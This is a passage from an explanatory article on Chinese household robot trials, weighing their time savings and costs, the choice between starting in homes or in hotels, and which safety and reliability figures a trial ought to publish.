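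Upkeep also reduces the time saved. Three such chores a day at 2.75 minutes each save about 58 minutes a week. If charging, cleaning the grippers, remapping and installing updates take half an hour a week, 28 minutes remain. At 50 yuan an hour, 100,000 yuan, the top of the price range in GigaAI's survey, would buy 2,000 hours of human cleaning, or more than seven and a half hours a week for five years. 人民日报海外版 quoted an internet joke that a humanoid costing over 10,000 yuan is less useful at home than a 3,000-yuan robot vacuum cleaner.

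The calculation is different for people who can't do the chore themselves. Someone who can't bend down to a washing machine may be willing to spend 20 minutes supervising a robot, because the alternative is dirty clothes or waiting for a carer. But they may also be unable to pick up what the robot drops, so *c* could be the time until a relative arrives. GigaAI most wants to reach households with older people, children or pets, which would benefit most from a reliable robot but are also where failures would matter most.

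### Homes first, or hotels first

Zhu argues that household robots have to learn in real homes because, unlike controlled laboratories, homes are messy and constantly changing. Christoforos Mavrogiannis, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, said in AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms* (2026) that "we don't have a robot internet yet", and that researchers learn much more from deploying a robot than from keeping it in the lab. Hu, an engineer at X Square, told AFP that data from completely unfamiliar homes was very helpful for improving the robot.

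Huang Qingqiu of Moqi would rather start in hotels and serviced apartments, because the work there is frequent and complex and the developer can collect the data. Wu Yuhan, a co-founder of Zeno Robotics (芝诺), has a similar plan for hotels, laundries and care facilities. At November's exhibition in Wuzhen, two of Zeno's wheeled robots spread a quilt together, and if one lost its grip, the other paused until it had recovered. Both men have a commercial interest in this route, but a robot's reliability can be shown much faster in a hotel than in a home. Showing that a robot can make a bed with 99.6% reliability takes around 750 attempts without a failure. That would take just over two years in a home where it makes one bed a day, and less than four days in a hotel where it makes 200.

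Hotels offer a robot much less variety to learn from than private homes do. It may learn little about bunk beds or a cat under the duvet from two hundred identical rooms. Staff can also keep guests away while it works, so a perfect record there would be evidence that it makes beds well, but hardly any that it is safe near a crawling baby. Starting outside private homes isn't automatically safer either, because care home residents are often frailer than the average family.

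In practice, GigaAI has moved closer to Huang's position than Zhu's argument suggests. It began in an apartment complex, and in August it called furniture malls a "中转站" (transfer station) on the way to the home, citing their advantages in data variety and security. Ye told 房 and colleagues that safely putting a robot into ordinary families' hands requires long testing in real settings and should be approached with a sense of awe.

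Researchers who aren't selling a robot are more cautious about what robots can do now. Li Yonglu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University said that robots still struggle with judgement, understanding and reasoning, beyond movement and handling. This also affects safety, because a robot has to judge that a half-full glass at the edge of a table is about to fall. Liu sees intelligence, dependable safety, cost and social trust as the four hurdles. He thinks the greatest challenge is getting a robot to keep working safely and reliably in a changing home, which is much harder than completing any single action. He also wants robots for older people and children to strengthen human care rather than replace it.

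Both routes have a place, and the choice between them should depend more on the chore than on the building. Folding dry laundry in a family's home, with an adult nearby, is low-risk and gives GigaAI the variety it wants. Frying and chopping should wait until the robot has a long record in kitchens without children. According to 人民日报海外版, the industry has similarly modest expectations: over the next three to five years, the robots most likely to reach ordinary homes first will patrol, fetch things, do simple tidying or give older people non-medical help.

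### What a trial should publish

GigaAI could answer many of these questions by publishing a few figures from its trial, for each home as well as on average.

| Figure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Interventions per hour | All interventions divided by hours of chores, with remote help listed separately |
| Completed chores | Finished chores as a share of all requests, including those the robot refused or abandoned |
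| Time | Minutes the robot took, and minutes the residents spent setting up, watching and putting things right |
| Breakages | Every damaged object, with its value and the chore involved |
| Injuries | Every injury to a person or pet, however small, plus near misses such as a dropped knife |
| Weeks of continued use | Weeks in which the family still asked the robot to do chores |

If 100 robots each worked two hours a day for 90 days, they would complete 18,000 hours. Even if no one were injured in that time, the true injury rate could still be as high as about one per 6,000 hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. A family using its robot two hours a day would reach 6,000 hours in just over eight years. A trial of this size can therefore rule out frequent injuries but not rare, serious ones, so near misses are worth recording too.

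Continued use is the easiest of these figures to collect and one of the hardest to inflate. Families may try a free robot for a fortnight out of curiosity, so GigaAI should report how many still use it after 12 weeks and why the others stopped. It should also exclude idle weeks from the hours it reports, because including them would make the rates of breakage and injury look lower.
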